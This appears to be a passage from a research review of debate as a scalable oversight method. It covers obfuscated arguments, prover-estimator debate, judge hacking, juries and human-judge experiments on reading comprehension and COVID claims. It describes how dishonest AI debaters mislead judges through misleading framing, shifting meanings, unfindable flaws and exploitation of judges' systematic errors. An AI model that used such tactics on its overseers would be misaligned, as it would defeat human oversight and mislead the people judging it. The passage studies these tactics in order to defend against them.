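Besides dodging questions, dishonest debaters won by controlling how the judge thought about the problem. They broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking the dishonest case did worse than one who built their own. In response, the team made the format symmetrical. Both debaters wrote at the same time, had to argue for a position, and could attack the other's.

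Next, the team made the debates recursive, so that each round narrowed the dispute to one part of an argument. Under the resulting rules, each debater supports its position with two to four claims, all within 250 characters, and then objects to the other side's claims. The other side concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To test the hardest case, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

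Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a version of the ice puzzle, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater switched to whichever meaning suited the point under attack. The honest debater could explain the switch, but the explanation was hard to fit into the character limit and hard for a judge to follow, and in practice it didn't work reliably. The team used cross-examination to address this problem.

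The team also told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A judge who catches a debater in a lie can then rule against it immediately, which is much easier than weighing two whole cases. The assumption is false when both debaters are lying, as they may be early in training. Barnes and colleagues worried that judges who follow it might not reward a debater for becoming somewhat more honest, and that training might therefore never reach full honesty.

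### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination didn't help with the next problem, which came up when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She believed that, ignoring friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater she could argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, that the water would squirt farther from one pipe. As the honest debater she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't say where.

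This is an obfuscated argument. Recursive debate depends on the rule that the judge takes an argument to be sound if the opponent can't show a flaw in it, and an obfuscated argument breaks that rule.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate uses a clearer example, which Barnes introduced in 2020. Let *x* be the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors on an ordinary computer. Debater A dishonestly claims that *x* is prime. As proof, it divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Debater B can show that at least one range does, but can't identify which, so it has to guess. A then divides the range B picks into ten, and so on. If *x* has 600 digits, B's chance of ending on one of the two factors is about 2 in 10⁶⁰⁰.

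The judge finally sees a single number, correctly finds that it doesn't divide *x*, and rules for A. In the 2019 experiments, judges failed because debaters confused them, but here even a perfect judge would give the wrong verdict.

Giving the judge a little more time doesn't help much. Suppose exactly one of the 970,299 small claims in the earlier example is false, and the judge needs ten seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take almost 2,700 hours. In ten minutes the judge could check 60, with a 0.006% chance of finding the false one. To the judge, a sound argument of this length looks the same as one with a single hidden flaw. The judge could reject any argument that is too long to check, but then honest debaters would lose whenever the truth needs a long argument.

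In the pipes debate, a judge could have compared the two cases as a whole and perhaps found the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on such comparisons because they expected judgments about one narrow claim to carry over better to subjects the judge doesn't understand.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate removes the need for B to find the flaw. Debater A, the prover, still divides a claim into smaller claims. Debater B, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. One debate goes as follows:

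1. A answers the question, and B gives the probability that the answer is yes. A receives a small reward if its answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
2. A says whether B's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few smaller claims.
3. B gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A computer uses these probabilities to draw a set of true and false values, and works out whether the larger claim would hold. A gains if B's earlier probability was wrong in the direction A predicted, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
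5. A picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. When a claim is small enough, a person judges it. A gains or loses depending on how far B's probability was from the person's answer, and in which direction.

Whatever A gains, B loses. The person answers only at the end, about one small claim.

Suppose A's main claim is false and rests on a hundred smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. B can say that the main claim is certainly false, that exactly one of the hundred is false, and that each has a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so A gains nothing in step 4. A then picks a claim and says that 99% is too low. A gains 0.01 if the claim is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false, so on average A gains nothing. In the older protocol, A won because B couldn't locate the false claim, but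 here A would have to locate it to gain anything on average.

B must not be able to win by doubting everything. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion. B dishonestly gives a 10% chance to the true claim that most of them do, and A says this is too low. If B then gives accurate probabilities for the individual papers, the computer's draw will show a majority and A gains 0.9. To avoid this, B has to pretend there is a 90% chance that at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers are unsound. B must then give these papers, on average, at least a 23% chance of being unsound, so A can pick a sound paper to which B gives a probability of 77% or less. When a person confirms that the paper is sound, A gains at least 0.23.

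But if only 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, B can defend the same lie by doubting each of those 50 by about 2%, and A then gains almost nothing by being right.

The stability condition rules out arguments of this second kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. This ρ corresponds to the fractional block sensitivity that Li and colleagues use, so it is 4 for the majority of 66 papers and 50 for the majority of 50. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that B loses more when it is caught than it gained by lying earlier. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 revision corrected.

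A needs stability to win with a true claim, but B doesn't need it to resist a false one. The protocol therefore rejects true answers that have no stable argument, which makes it less useful but is safer than accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. They suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical proofs and prover-estimator debate for messier evidence.

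The bound on B's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is about 33,000 for five claims and about a billion for ten. It would be far too large for 99 papers at once, so A would have to divide them into small groups. The proof also shows only that a suitable B exists. It constructs B through a learning procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers.

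### An attempt to train it

The first attempt to train models with this protocol made little progress. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about passages of several thousand words. In place of a human judge, more capable language models checked each final claim several times and took a majority vote. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to these verdicts, and the prover was trained with reinforcement learning.

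With the smallest model, at one billion parameters, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% over 100 rounds of training, with no upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator had access to the passage but kept giving probabilities near 50%.

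Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their claim that this is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in practice, and not merely a matter of scale. The prover's behavior barely changed during training, so training had hardly selected any strategy, and the models seem to have been too weak to divide up a claim. Guan and Hou also say that the result doesn't refute prover-estimator debate, and that they never tested that method on obfuscated arguments. They do show that a model won't necessarily learn to be honest just because honesty is provably the best strategy.

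There is little other evidence about how common obfuscated arguments would be. Irving has said that scalable oversight experiments since the original debate paper have been too underpowered to detect the problem. If he is right, the small number of obfuscated arguments reported in later studies is weak evidence about whether stronger debaters would use them. He hopes for more experiments with human participants and for question sets designed to provoke such arguments.

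### Judge hacking and juries

Prover-estimator debate still ends with a person's answer, and if that answer is wrong in a predictable way, the debaters can exploit the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input as an open problem for their protocol and cite Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata also study judge hacking, which means winning debates by exploiting a judge's predictable mistakes instead of by being right, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, they show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, call urgently for solutions, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. Irving and Britain's AI Security Institute had already suggested in 2025 that using several judges might help. Carro and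 colleagues also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debaters learned to hack a stand-in judge during training.

Whether a jury helps depends on how much its members' blind spots overlap. Suppose again that each judge gets 1% of small questions wrong, but that three judges now decide by majority and their blind spots are independent. A debater then needs one of the roughly 0.03% of questions that at least two judges get wrong. The chance that a 100-step argument contains a question the debater can exploit falls from 63% to 3%.

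If all three judges share half of their errors, the chance is 40%. Adding more judges of the same kind barely lowers it. Even an unlimited number would share errors on 0.5% of questions, which gives a 39% chance. If the judges share all their errors, the chance stays at 63%.

A jury can even do worse than a single judge. If four in five people misread a certain question, the honest debater has a 20% chance of winning before one judge chosen at random, but about a 1% chance before a jury of eleven that decides by majority vote. Questions like this need judges who don't make the common mistake, and someone has to identify those judges without already knowing the answer.

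It can be hard to find judges whose errors differ. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible juries of three from five small language models. The best jury beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes. People may well differ more than these models do, but they share an education, a language and many biases.

Juries also don't help with obfuscated arguments. If the flaw is among the 970,298 claims that nobody looked at, every juror can correctly judge the one claim they are shown, and the jury will still unanimously reach the wrong verdict. A jury might help with the tactics seen in 2019 if some jurors notice a shift in meaning that others miss. But very capable judges who had an hour also failed against those tactics, which suggests that many judges made the same mistakes.

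Researchers disagree about whether problems like these can be solved in time. In August 2026, Irving, now chief scientist at a new organization, Resolution, debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expects superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving signaled strong disagreement. They were discussing alignment as a whole, but the dispute also matters for human judges, because some institution would have to select the judges and discover which mistakes they share before the debaters learn to exploit those mistakes.

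## Experiments in which human judges lacked the source text

Much of the human evidence on debate comes from four studies, published between 2022 and 2024, that used the same set of reading comprehension questions. In the first two, reading arguments for both sides did not help the judges. In the later two, judges who never saw the text the questions were about chose the right answer 84% and 88% of the time. The later studies differed from the earlier ones in several ways, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement.

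### The questions

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built the *QuALITY* question set to test whether language models understand long texts. It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens. Writers read each text in full before composing questions about it. Two groups of readers then answered the questions, one with no time limit and the other with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to answer. The "hard" subset consists of the questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong, about half of the total. When three new readers answered a sample of hard questions without a time limit, their majority answer was right 89% of the time.

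Questions like these suit debate because a debater who has read the story can spare the judge from reading it. They are also easier to settle with a short quotation than their name suggests. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for long-text models, reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most QuALITY questions. Pang and colleagues' untimed readers thought that only 26% of the hard questions required a third of the text or more.

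The debate experiments kept two of the four options for each question, the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

### Judges who could skim the story

The first two studies let judges see the story for a limited time. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds with the material and another 30 to choose an answer. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with both sides' excerpts, or the story with excerpts and arguments.

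On the largest group of questions, about half the total, the workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. The ranking was the same on the remaining questions. Debate therefore beat the story-alone baseline, but the excerpts account for the whole improvement. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

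In the earlier study, neither side could reply to the other, so false arguments went unanswered. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals and recruited better judges in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They picked 32 people from 144 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork, kept the best 16 after a pilot, and allowed five minutes for each verdict. Judges gave a verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals, and they could abstain. At first, the bonus scheme made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure.

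With arguments and rebuttals, the judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With only the story and the excerpts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the team changed the bonuses so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were 75% sure, the error rate fell to about 13% in both conditions. The arguments made no statistically significant difference in any of these comparisons, although a study with 16 judges could easily miss a small effect. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result, since members of the team rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and 90% of the rebuttals on the correct side clearly answered the opposing argument.

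### Judges who never saw the story

Michael and colleagues suspected that the earlier judges had paid the debaters little attention because they had learned as much by skimming the text as the debaters could tell them. Their judges saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could question both sides after each round and decided when to stop.

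One question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a story called *The Cool War*, sold small arms to the Cubans. Debater B said that Pashkov wanted them to make trouble for the Americans, and quoted his remark that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States." Debater A said that Pashkov wanted a scapegoat. After the opening statements, the judge gave B a 70% chance of being right. A then quoted passages from later in the story, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car. B didn't contest this, and the judge ended 99% sure of A's answer, which was correct. When a lone consultant argued for B's answer to the same question, the judge got it wrong. The debate ran into at least a second week, since partway through it the judge apologized for having misread the statements "last week".

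Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and in 74% of the 96 consultancies. The difference is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and it stayed so after an adjustment for who was judging. The consultancies began in June 2023, four months after the first debates, so the mix of participants and their experience differed between the two. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and showed the judge about 3.5% of the story. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

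The same study also tested GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, and debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it did so as a consultant, judges still chose the right answer 87% of the time, compared with only 74% when it argued for the right one. It also argued poorly in general, since it quoted much less of the story than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

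### AI debaters

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage with AI debaters. They had a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, write 16 versions of every argument. Another copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, picked the most persuasive one. Each debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, so the judge read up to 900 words. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

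The team hired 30 people at $35 an hour. The recruits practiced for a week on easier questions and saw the correct answers afterward. In a second week, they judged hard questions without seeing the answers. The team kept 21 recruits, based on how well their verdicts agreed with the others' and how well they explained their verdicts. These judges then spent one or two hours on a game that teaches people to match their confidence to their accuracy. During the main test, they never learned whether they had been right.

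The main test covered 47 questions and produced 953 verdicts. Judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. On a separate set of 24 questions, when they saw only the question and its two answers, they were right 60% of the time. Because the questions were different, debate's apparent gain of 28 points over this baseline is approximate, but it is far too large for the difference in questions to be a likely explanation.

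Khan and colleagues also used models as judges. On the 47 questions, GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy, 48% with no help and about 92% when it could read the whole story. In a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters, those that won more often also led the model judges to more accurate verdicts, so extra persuasive skill helped the honest side more in debates. Consultants that won more often led the judges to less accurate verdicts.

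That result has two limits. Choosing the best of 16 drafts puts much less pressure on a debater than a long training run would. Also, the models' developers had trained them to be honest, so a model assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded. The team worked to reduce these concessions, but a debater with no reluctance to lie might do better.

The one-turn figures in the table below are for the largest group of questions. The two-turn figures come from the first bonus scheme and count abstentions as failures.

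| Study | Judges | Story | Time | Debaters | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 online workers | Visible | 90 seconds, plus 30 to answer | Freelance writers | 71.7% | 73.3% with excerpts; 68.0% with story only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | Visible | 5 minutes per verdict | Freelance writers | 72.2% | 74.8% with excerpts |
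| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly student debaters | Hidden | No limit | The same 19 people | 84% | 74% in consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained and selected workers | Hidden | No stated limit | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% in consultancy; 60% with no help |

### Why the results changed

Different baselines partly explain the different results. Judges who could skim the story were right about 70% of the time without any arguments, which left less room for debate to improve their accuracy. When the story was hidden, accuracy without arguments was between 50% and 60%. The later studies also compared debate mainly with consultancy, which is easier to beat than well-chosen excerpts. No study has kept the same debates, judges and time limits and changed only whether the story was visible.

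Access to genuine quotations doesn't explain why some experiments succeeded and others failed, because the judges in 2022 had them too and could click on an excerpt to see its place in the story. Together, the studies suggest that quotations help judges more than the arguments around them do. In 2022, excerpts raised judges' accuracy, but adding arguments didn't raise it further. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that a GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate when it read only quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone, since a debater can lie more easily in its own words. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey partway through that project, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations.

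No experiment has hidden the story from human judges and shown them only the quotations, without the arguments, so it isn't clear how much of the 84% or 88% accuracy came from the arguments. Even a judge who reads only quotations benefits from having two sides, though, because each side has a reason to find the passages that the other would leave out. The consultancies failed mostly because they had no opposing side to find those passages.

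*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a later experiment with trained AI debaters and model judges, came closer to separating the two effects. It included a condition called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither case responds to the other. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two, and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of debate's advantage over consultancy therefore came from seeing both cases. The exchange between the debaters added 0.3 percentage points on easier questions and 3.7 on harder ones. If people respond the same way, this would fit the two-turn study, where judges who had read both cases gained nothing from the rebuttals.

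Debater skill probably matters too. Khan and colleagues repeated their human test with two weaker debaters, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, and judges did worse, but the questions were also different. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 78% of the time with GPT-4, but that difference could be due to chance.

In the one direct test of letting judges take part, Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters between rounds or read a finished transcript. The result surprised the team, and it matters in practice because many people can read a finished transcript whenever they choose. Michael and colleagues had found in pilots that debates without a judge's comments were confusing and often ended too soon, but their debaters were people, who sometimes overestimated how clear they had been.

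None of the four studies compared trained judges with untrained ones. Training and feedback can't be enough on their own, since the one-turn study also screened its workers and told them after every question whether they were right. The workers' accuracy rose by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, whether or not they saw arguments. Individual ability may matter more. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' study were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time.

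### Minutes, rounds and words

Only the two unsuccessful studies limited judges' time. In pilots for the one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference for judges with arguments to read. Most workers didn't use all their time. In the main experiment, half of those with arguments answered within 57 seconds, and workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. For the two-turn study, the team chose a five-minute limit because it was more than most judges needed. In an untimed pilot, the typical judge spent 73 seconds on the opening arguments and 56 on the rebuttals.

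Time may still matter. Judges who had the story could spend extra minutes reading it, which would help them with or without a debate. The successful studies hid the story and set no strict time limits. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 verdicts and report more than a thousand hours of judging. If both totals cover the same work, a verdict took over nine minutes on average, perhaps twice as long as it takes to read 900 words. Michael and colleagues treat their results as evidence about judging under limited time, but their judges lost points for extra rounds, not extra minutes.

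The evidence about the number of rounds is mixed. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once. The scoring penalty for another round was small enough that judges should usually have continued, and the team suspected that they stopped to avoid the effort. The team thought a compulsory extra round would easily fix this, but the study didn't test whether it would have changed the verdicts. Some judges may have stopped early because a false argument had already convinced them.

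Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds partly to prevent this. Seven of the 16 judges in their survey wanted more rounds. But more rounds didn't help model judges. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed roughly level for up to six rounds, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell after the second. *Training Language Models to Win Debates* also found no difference between one-turn and two-turn debates.

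Argument length doesn't seem to make much difference to people either. One of Khan and colleagues' preliminary experiments compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with ones of 300 to 350. More than half of the judges surveyed found longer arguments easier to judge. Yet across all the team's experiments with GPT-4 debaters, accuracy on finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92%, even though the questions, models and word limits varied.

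### The mistakes judges made

Both teams that hid the story read every debate that a judge got wrong and recorded the causes, often more than one per debate. The most common cause in each study was the honest debater's failure to use good evidence in the story. This contributed to 46% of the errors in Michael and colleagues' debates and 67% in Khan and colleagues'. A better debater could avoid these errors, so both teams expect accuracy to rise as AI systems improve. Michael and colleagues add that dishonest debaters would improve too.

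| Cause | Errors in debates, Michael and colleagues | Errors in debates, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed or misread something clear | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the other side | 21% | 26% |
| Debate was confusing | 4% | 9% |

The percentages for Michael and colleagues come from only about 25 debates. The figure for false intuitions still matters because mistakes that come from common intuitions may be systematic. Human debaters may have been better than GPT-4-Turbo at exploiting such intuitions, but the difference might also come from the judges or from how each team sorted the errors.

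In consultancies, the main problem was that judges couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. This contributed to 52% of the errors in one study and 74% in the other. When judges asked for contrary evidence and received none, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

The judges' confidence was informative in both studies, but not equally. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. Under the scoring rule, the judges averaged −0.89, while always answering 50% would have scored −1. Had they put 84% on their chosen answer every time, they would have averaged between −0.7 and −0.8, so overconfidence cancelled much of the benefit of their accuracy. Khan and colleagues' judges, who had practiced calibration, tended to be underconfident. They were at least 75% confident on 65%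 of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

Combining several of these judges' verdicts raised accuracy further, to between 95% and 98% when verdicts were weighted by the judges' confidence. This suggests many of a judge's errors weren't shared by the others. But each judge had read a newly generated debate on the question, so combining verdicts also reduced the effect of debates in which the honest side happened to argue badly. Khan and colleagues couldn't say whether combining judges or combining debates helped more.

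### A hidden story and a gap in reasoning

The main objection to the successful experiments is that their judges lacked information, not ability. Anyone can understand the sentence about the invoice once they have seen it. If a future AI's best evidence is a step in a proof or a pattern in a million measurements, showing it to the judge may not help them decide. Carro and colleagues, following Kenton and colleagues' 2024 paper, argue that verified quotations and privileged access to the truth limit how well QuALITY can test the benefits that theory predicts for debate.

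Michael and colleagues accept that they tested only a limited kind of expertise. They argue that future AI systems will know far more than their judges, and that hiding a text imitates this better than letting the judge skim it. The judge also couldn't win by reading the whole story in quotations, because the debates revealed so little of it. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge, such as an expert's trained intuition, may not be reducible to a few quotable facts. This difficulty seems to arise even with short stories. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

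Khan and colleagues hid the text because a judge who can work out the answer alone may ignore the debate. Before turning to QuALITY, they had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard question sets. On nine of them, it did worse than when it answered the questions directly. A weaker judge, Claude 2, didn't benefit from GPT-4's debates either. The team blamed the models' weak reasoning as judges and the debaters' tendency to concede when assigned a wrong answer. They recommended QuALITY because it avoids both problems. This is a reasonable way to choose a test, but it means debate succeeded on a task where it had a good chance of working.

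They also say that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, because otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a different story. They expect useful debates to rely on trusted sources, data or simulations. They leave open whether the method works when a question depends on a much larger body of evidence.

Later research has mostly replaced the human judges with models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that models with greater general ability oversaw debates on QuALITY better, while the opposing model's ability made little difference. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that the usual measure of success, a judge's improvement over consultancy, is the wrong one for alignment. The objection has some force because training depends on how much more reward an AI gets for honesty than for deception, and debate can beat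 consultancy without making that difference large.

Shah and colleagues reviewed this line of work in 2025 and concluded that the field needed more experiments with people to find out whether human judges exceed the competence threshold that Irving and Askell proposed. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which hid no text from its human judges, is one response.

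## Experiments in which judges began with an opinion

When experimenters hid the story, judges had little reason to prefer either answer before the debate began. Outside an experiment, judges will often have an opinion already, and someone with ten minutes can easily skim for the arguments that agree with it and stop there. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports an existing belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, also warn about automation bias, in which people assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to contrary evidence. They cite a review that found automation bias gets worse as mental load increases.

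Researchers ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate, because final accuracy alone doesn't show how many judges the debate corrected or misled. If 60 of 100 judges start with the right answer and 70 finish with it, the debate may have corrected 10 and misled none, or corrected 30 and misled 20. Researchers also recruit people with opposing beliefs, because if nearly everyone started out right, a debate that only reinforced first impressions would look like a success.

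### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges decided whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a pool of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles.

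In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round. The debaters could cite both reliable and unreliable web sources, which the judge could not consult. In consultancy, one copy of GPT-4o argued alone. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The abstract reports that debate helped mainstream judges more than skeptics, by 15.2 percentage points versus 4.7, but these figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. Both groups were about seven points more accurate after debate than in their own first answers. The difference arose in consultancy, where skeptics improved from 59.3% to 64.3% but mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only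 39.5% of the time when the consultant argued for a wrong one, compared with 60.9% for skeptics. People who distrust official advice may also distrust a confident chatbot, but the study didn't test this.

Mainstream judges moved from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15.5% of sessions, whether they had a debate or a consultant. But they abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies and only 8.6% of debates. For this group, the second debater helped only by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. The results for all judges were similar. At every level of initial confidence, judges were significantly less likely to give up a right answer in a debate than in a consultancy, but debate did not correct significantly more wrong answers.

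Debate also made judges' confidence somewhat more realistic. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

One weakness of these comparisons is that skeptics' initial answers were almost as accurate (about 61%) as those of mainstream judges (about 64%). A person's general view of the pandemic often doesn't determine whether they answer a specific question correctly. For example, someone who trusts masks may wrongly reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. The study therefore compares people with different outlooks, rather than people who start out right with people who start out wrong.

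Second, all 68 judges did the consultancies first. The team then chose 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had more practice and were probably better at weighing arguments, which could account for some of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy. These differences do not affect the improvement from 63.2% to 70.1%, which compares the same people before and after.

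The same paper covers climate change, but with only language models as judges. GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged 184 claims. Consultants who argued for wrong answers sharply lowered the judges' accuracy, while debates had a steadier effect. These results are weak evidence about people who hold strong beliefs about the climate.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o personas built from the participants' ages, politics, education and answers about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human participants. But the persona judges matched the participants' verdicts only a little more often than chance would predict. They agreed with the human verdict on the same claim in 66.1% of debates, while two unrelated judges with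 these accuracies would agree in about 61%.

### Judges who know what the AI thinks

A judge's opinion can also come from the AI under evaluation. People who check a powerful model's work may have seen its answer, or be able to guess it, and may expect it to be right because the model usually is. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator deciding whether a model is telling the truth when it says it is aligned. They ran two experiments in which participants knew the AI was usually but not always right.

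In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess and then questioned GPT-3.5, which had already answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. The typical participant spent about seven minutes on each question.

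Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. Those who read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on improvement. On the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were right significantly more often than the others. The team hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. But these questions matter most for training, because a judge who always defers to the AI never penalizes its mistakes.

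Participants gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer this time. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that deceives competently.

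The second experiment gave people much more time. The team paid 106 freelancers at least $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions on similar subjects. Participants gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 that was again right 75% of the time, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of suggested research questions from GPT-4. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%.

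On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in a group offered an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and suggest that people trusted the whole answer more whenever they found support for any part of it. Another possible explanation is that the web pages a layperson finds on these subjects encourage the same mistakes. Giving a judge more time may therefore strengthen a mistaken first belief instead of correcting it.

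Knowing the AI's answer may also hold back the best judges. Two of the ten people who had not seen it scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had. Two others scored 50% and 58%. With a group this small, the spread could be due to chance.

Neither experiment tested a full debate, because the model gave two arguments but no replies to either. But the results show a gap in the evidence for debate, which in the human experiments had beaten only consultants with assigned answers. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method helped people judge better than advice from a modern AI that chose its own answer.

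### Short debates about unfamiliar science

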